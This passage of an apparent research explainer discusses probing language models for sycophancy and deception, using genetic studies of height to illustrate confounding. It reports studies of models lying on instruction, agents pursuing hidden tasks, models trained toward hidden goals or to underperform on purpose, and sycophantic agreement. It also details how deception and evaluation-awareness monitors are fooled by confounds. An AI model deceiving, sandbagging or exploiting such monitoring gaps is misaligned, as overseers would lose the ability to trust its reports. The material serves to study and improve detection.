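Many SAE probes leave out most of the features, so these results may not count against adding up SAE features. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* describes the usual procedure, which ranks features by contrast and trains a probe on only the top k. In the label-noise test of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, k was 128 out of about 16,000. If a tendency is spread across many weak features, this selection discards most of its signal before training, whereas a linear probe on activations still has access to it. Moustafa and colleagues trained on all the SAE features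 and got near-equal results, which fits this explanation. However, they used different models and data, and an SAE probe can also do worse because the signal is in the reconstruction error.

An auditor could tell these explanations apart by training probes on one SAE and one dataset while raising k from ten features to the whole dictionary, much as the schizophrenia researchers loosened their threshold. If accuracy on unseen data kept improving beyond the first few hundred features, the tendency would probably be spread across many features in that dictionary. If accuracy levelled off early and below that of a linear probe, the missing signal would more likely be in the reconstruction error.

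Linear probes can also fail on combinations of familiar concepts that did not occur together in training. For example, the training data might pair one concept with a second and the second with a third, but never the first with the third. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that both linear probes and SAEs fail on such combinations when a model has more concepts than dimensions. Interference is a likely reason, because training can make a probe's overlaps with irrelevant features cancel for combinations in the training data but not for others. The paper proposes keeping the SAE's dictionary but computing a sparse code separately for each activation instead of using the SAE's encoder. That could reduce interference, but a sparsity penalty would still remove small coefficients.

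### Where SAE features help

SAE features are sometimes the better input. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they beat the standard methods on some individual datasets, but not consistently. In tests by Moustafa and colleagues, they raised the AUROC of the mass-mean probe from 0.53 to 0.63 on lies that the model told about itself. Averaged over all four test sets, though, the AUROC rose only from 0.46 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

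SAE features can also show what has changed inside a model. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge factual statements either honestly or deceptively. Deceptive instructions reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements from 97 to 10 per cent. Linear probes trained on 5,000 examples could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" under either instruction. The SAE features added information about how the two conditions differed. On simple statements about cities, they shifted most around layers 10 to 15, and several individual features changed consistently when the model was told to deceive.

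On more varied statements, a two-dimensional plot of the activations no longer separated true from false, while the SAE features still showed a clear shift between honest and deceptive instructions. These results aren't directly comparable, because a two-dimensional plot discards nearly all the information in the activations and the two methods measured different things. Long and colleagues describe the features that changed as a compact "honesty subspace", which suggests that lying on instruction is concentrated in fairly few features, though lying without being told to may not be.

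Goodfire, which has worked with Rakuten on SAE probes for detecting personal information, argues that published comparisons may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This is a reasonable criticism of some benchmarks, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method. It applies less well to the Google DeepMind result, where linear probes still did better on test data that deliberately differed from the training data.

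## Telling a real tendency from a confounded signal

A score that adds up thousands of weak features can predict sycophancy on fresh prompts either because the features track sycophancy or because they track something that tends to accompany it in the auditor's data, such as longer answers. This kind of confounding is a bigger problem for sums than for single features, because adding up thousands of small effects also adds up thousands of small biases, as geneticists found when they studied height.

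### Natural selection for height in Europe

From 2012, several groups reported that average polygenic scores for height rise from southern to northern Europe more steeply than chance could explain, and concluded that natural selection was responsible. Most of them took the weights for these scores from GIANT, a consortium that combined 79 association studies covering 253,288 people. In 2019 two teams repeated the analysis with weights from about 337,000 people of British ancestry in the UK Biobank, and most of the evidence for selection disappeared.

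*Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) measured how much average scores differ among 19 European populations. If they differed only by chance, the statistic would be about 18.

| Source of the weights | All variants with p below 0.01 | Clearly significant variants only |
|---|---|---|
| GIANT | 1,100 | 48 |
| UK Biobank | 64 | 33 |

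The excess over chance disappeared when the weights came from comparisons between siblings in the UK Biobank, though sibling estimates are also noisier.

The likely cause is population stratification, in which groups within a sample differ in their genes and also differ in the trait for some unrelated reason. If northern Europeans are taller because of their environment, any variant that is more common in the north will seem to add height. The bias in each variant's estimate is tiny. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, compared the GIANT and UK Biobank estimates for 1,652 variants and found that they agreed well (r² = 0.78). Variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have higher estimates in GIANT, but this pattern explained only 6 per cent of the variation in the disagreements. When northern and southern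 scores are compared, however, these small biases add up across variants, while much of the other disagreement averages out.

Most of GIANT's individual associations are still sound, and some selection for height may be real. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* found a correlation between a measure of recent selection and variants' association with height. The correlation was 0.012 in comparisons between siblings and 0.022 in ordinary population data.

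### A bias too small to notice

In the earlier example, the auditor has 16,384 features and 5,000 training examples. Together, 1,000 of the features explain 20 per cent of the variation in sycophancy, and each of them has a correlation of about 0.014 with it. Suppose that more sycophantic answers also tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.2. This is realistic, since *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.178 across 1,200 responses from Gemini models. Suppose also that every feature has a correlation of either 0.05 or −0.05 with length.

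Each feature then has a false correlation with sycophancy of ±0.05 × 0.2 = ±0.01. This moves its z-score by about 0.7, which is less than the noise and far below the Bonferroni threshold of 4.7. But the score multiplies each feature's weight by its activity. The weight is off by ±0.01, and the activity includes ±0.05 times the length. The two signs always match, so every feature adds 0.0005 times the length to the score, and 16,384 features add 8.2 times the length. The real signal in the score has a typical size of only 0.45, and everything else, mostly random error that partly cancels, has a typical size of 2.2. The score's correlation with length is therefore about 0.96.

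| Where length and sycophancy are related | Score's correlation with sycophancy in the test data |
|---|---|
| Neither training nor test data | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.22 |
| Training data only | 0.02 |

The bias makes the score look twice as good on test data from the same source, but nearly useless on data without the length difference. More training examples would reduce the random error but not the bias. If three strong features explained the same 20 per cent, a score using only those three would contain at most 0.04 times the length, compared with the same 0.45 of real signal. Similarly, GIANT's scores had far less excess variation when they included only the clearly significant variants.

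### What else differs between honest and deceptive examples

Honest and deceptive examples usually differ in more than honesty. TruthfulQA, a widely used test, pairs questions with correct and incorrect answers. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) cites work by Namjoo and colleagues, who separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.715 using only negation, hedging and length, without reading the questions. Removing the most revealing pairs lowered the AUROC to 0.528.

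A prompt's template can reveal even more. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested, which researchers usually train on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, with the two groups matched for length, then rewrote ordinary requests in the style of a benchmark. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the test items written as conversation. A new probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. But those items all came from one dataset, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognise the dataset.

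Lie detectors have similar problems with system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. Researchers often create lies by instructing the model to lie, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first tested eight published probes on each answer with its own system prompt, then placed both answers after the persona's prompt. A further test pitted truth against obedience. Asked to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's correct answer appeared as (13) and its wrong answer as [11]. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

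| What the probe learned from | Own system prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The team's new training set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

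In the last test, a detector of obedience would have an AUROC near zero. The new training set includes examples where the system prompt demands a wrong answer, so it is unsurprising that the detector trained on it gets a perfect score on that test. The detector's result with the persona prompts is better evidence, because the training set contains no such personas.

More examples of the same kind can't always separate a real tendency from a confound. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be learning either, however many examples it has. With rivals the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for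 the true number is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the required answer.

Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma 2 9B that gave rivals a false answer every time. The probe's AUROC for the true number was 0.006, but a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations evidently still contained the true number, even though the first score might suggest that the model had hidden or discarded it. However, the second probe may only have been reading a copy of the number in the prompt.

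### Falsehood, role-play and intent

A perfect detector of falsehood would not be a detector of deception, because a false statement can be a joke or a line in a play, and a true one can mislead. In the position paper *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) used harmless falsehoods to test two probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probes flagged between 87 and 100 per cent of the examples in which the model was sarcastic, played "wrong answers only" or recited an actor's lines. They flagged fewer than 36 per cent of the examples in which it translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie, so text about deception does not always trigger them. When the model played a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96 per cent of its answers and the other flagged 4 per cent.

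Researchers also disagree about which answers a detector should flag. Gupta and colleagues count the peasant's false beliefs as honest because the model is openly playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's false beliefs as lies because they contradict the model's normal answers and can misinform people just as a deliberate lie would. A probe that scores well on such examples under one definition must score badly under the other.

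*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as knowing falsehoods, statements that the model itself represents as false. This definition leaves out intent and excludes both honest mistakes and misleading truths. The training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples and controls for length and the number of messages. In one test, AI agents had instructions to carry out a hidden task alongside their main one, and the best probes detected the hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987. The agents' steps before they began the hidden task counted as honest, so the probes could not have succeeded just by detecting the instruction.

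The same team tested probes on identical statements from two models. Both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. A probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It might have been detecting traces of that training rather than a lie, but another result makes this less likely. The team trained a model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers only. At a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, a probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's denials to business customers and only 2 per cent of the same model's denials to free users.

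This is good evidence that probes can detect more than surface cues, though they did not detect every hidden goal. The probe's AUROC was 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. A much simpler method, which compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie when asked, did about as well as the probe across the eight models with hidden goals (median AUROC 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe).

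It is still unclear whether any probe detects intent. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt for training explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in probes' performance, while the choice of training data explained 2.5 per cent. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes capture an intent to deceive. But a probe that tracks instructions would also depend heavily on the system prompt, and the tests by von Klinski and colleagues make that explanation plausible. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples needed to settle such questions because they can rarely label a model's answer confidently as strategic deception. UK AISI lists a related problem, that a probe may track what the model represents the user as believing instead of what the model itself represents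 as true.

Similarly, a probe meant to detect sycophancy may detect only agreement. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic training examples are honest agreements with a user who is right, so a probe that learned only agreement would get them wrong. On matters of opinion, an experimenter can test whether the model agrees with users on both sides. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a model that, on cats versus dogs, agreed with 100 per cent of users on one side and 95 per cent on the other. On vegetarianism, it agreed with 85 per cent on one side and none on the other, which looks more like an opinion than sycophancy.

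### Safeguards and what they leave open

Matched pairs are the closest equivalent to a sibling study in genetics. Each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a variant by chance, so genetic differences between siblings are unrelated to their region or ancestry. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs of conversations in which the user makes a true claim in one and a false claim in the other, and the assistant gives exactly the same reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right." The reply's length, tone and wording therefore cannot explain a difference between the two. The paper keeps only claims that a model correctly judges as true or false, so that agreement with a false claim is less likely to come from ignorance.

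But an experimenter, unlike nature, chooses what varies within a pair, and anything that changes along with the tendency remains a possible explanation. The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt was hardly affected by the shared persona prompt, yet it had the lowest score when truth conflicted with obedience. Similarly, *Rift* (2026) padded honest prompts to the length of the prompts for lies and still separated the two perfectly on 20 facts. This rules out length as the explanation, but the lies still came from role-play instructions. Matching can also fail because of a mistake in the analysis. An earlier sibling study seemed to confirm natural selection for height, but a software bug had left population structure in the results.

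Another safeguard is to adjust for principal components, the directions along which examples vary most. In the worked example, length accounts for about 40 times as much variance as any other direction, so adjusting for the largest component would remove most of the bias. A confounder that affects fewer features might not appear among the main components, and the adjustment will also remove the tendency itself if it appears there. All of GIANT's studies used this adjustment, but some were probably too small for it to work well. Berg and colleagues found no sign of selection in the UK Biobank's British sample even without adjustment, so having a uniform sample seems to have mattered more than adjusting.

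Shuffling the labels shows whether an association is stronger than chance would produce, but not what causes it. Shuffling also breaks the link between length and sycophancy, so the confounded score in the example would easily pass the test. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes a similar failure in networks that solve physics equations. Every concept tested passed a shuffling test because it varied smoothly in space, so the researchers compared against untrained networks instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends comparing against networks with random weights, which can reveal patterns that the method would find in any network. Neither shuffling nor random networks remove a confounder that the trained model represents. To control for length and template, the auditor can shuffle labels only among answers of similar length that share a template.

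Control tasks test specific alternative explanations. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that whether the text mentioned the user predicted sycophancy with only 50 to 56 per cent accuracy, so mentions of the user can't explain the success of its probes. The film-review control for Pandey's shared features had a similar purpose. These controls cover only the explanations researchers have thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confounder tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

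Testing on new situations can expose confounders that nobody thought of, if the new data do not share them. In earlier work, probes for evaluation awareness generalised across datasets, but nearly all those datasets had the same link between tests and benchmark formats. In *Did you lie?* (2026), probes trained with two other wordings of the follow-up question had a median balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the original wording. But the original method failed badly with the shared persona prompt, so results that barely change with the wording may still be confounded.

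A failure on new data is also hard to interpret. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on agreement about facts and tested them on agreement about opinions, and vice versa. AUROCs fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma 3 12B and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama probes may have learned something superficial, or the model may represent the two kinds of sycophancy differently. Retraining the probe for each situation can also change the result. For one prompt in Jayabahu's game, a retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a fixed probe had 0.986 on the same conversations. Both had been perfect on conversations with allies.

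Finally, the auditor has to account for how many probes or features she has tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each pairing of six datasets with 80 layers, and selected the best for each dataset. If 480 probes had no signal and independent errors, the best would typically have an AUROC of about 0.62 on 200 balanced test examples. The researchers therefore validated the six selected probes separately. For individual features, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies that keep the correlations among features but have no link of their own to the label. Features that clearly outperform their copies are unlikely to be chance findings. Both methods guard only against chance, so a feature that tracks a confound such as answer length could still pass.

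### Removing one feature, many features or a whole direction

Besides adding a direction d to the activation h, as in steering, an experimenter can remove it. If d has length 1, the result is

h′ = h − (h·d)d

To remove a group of SAE features, Tiwari and colleagues subtract each feature's contribution, its activity zⱼ times its direction dⱼ:

h′ = h − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ)

Even if an intervention changes behaviour, it may have done so by acting on the confounder. In the worked example, adding the direction of the score might make answers longer. If the grader also tends to rate longer answers as more sycophantic, sycophancy will seem to have increased. *The Granularity Gap* could not tell whether its judges scored longer answers higher for their length or because they contained more flattery. The experimenter should therefore check length, topic and tone after an intervention as well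 as before.

Testing a diffuse tendency one feature at a time would take an enormous number of answers. Suppose 1,000 features contribute equally to a sycophancy rate of 40 per cent. Removing one lowers the rate by 0.04 percentage points, and detecting that drop at two standard errors would take about 12 million answers with the feature and 12 million without it. Removing 100 features lowers the rate by four points, and detecting that would take about 1,200 answers with them and 1,200 without.

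Redundancy, which Pandey suspected among attention heads, can also hide the effect of removing a single feature. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biology model, removing two related features together always had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed eight features of an image classifier one at a time, and no predicted class changed. A null result like this could come from many small causes, a few redundant ones, or features that do nothing.

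Removing a group of features is more informative if the experimenter also removes random groups for comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studied tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing random groups of nine features with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The selected group was therefore important for the task, though its effect was concentrated in nine features rather than spread across many.

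For a diffuse tendency, the group of features to remove would be much larger, and the side effects of removing them would add up just as small biases do. If removing each of 1,000 features lowered the score on some unrelated test by 0.01 percentage points, nobody would notice the loss from any one feature, but removing them all could lower the score by 10 points. Sycophancy might then fall only because the model had become worse at following the conversation.

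Adding a whole direction has similar drawbacks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on two models and found that stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No method had a better trade-off between the two than prompting the model. To measure such side effects, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at a time and records how much every other behaviour on a list changes. Any such list is incomplete, so it can miss some of the damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose steering strengths that preserved performance on a set of protected benchmarks, and some of them still damaged abilities that those benchmarks did not cover.
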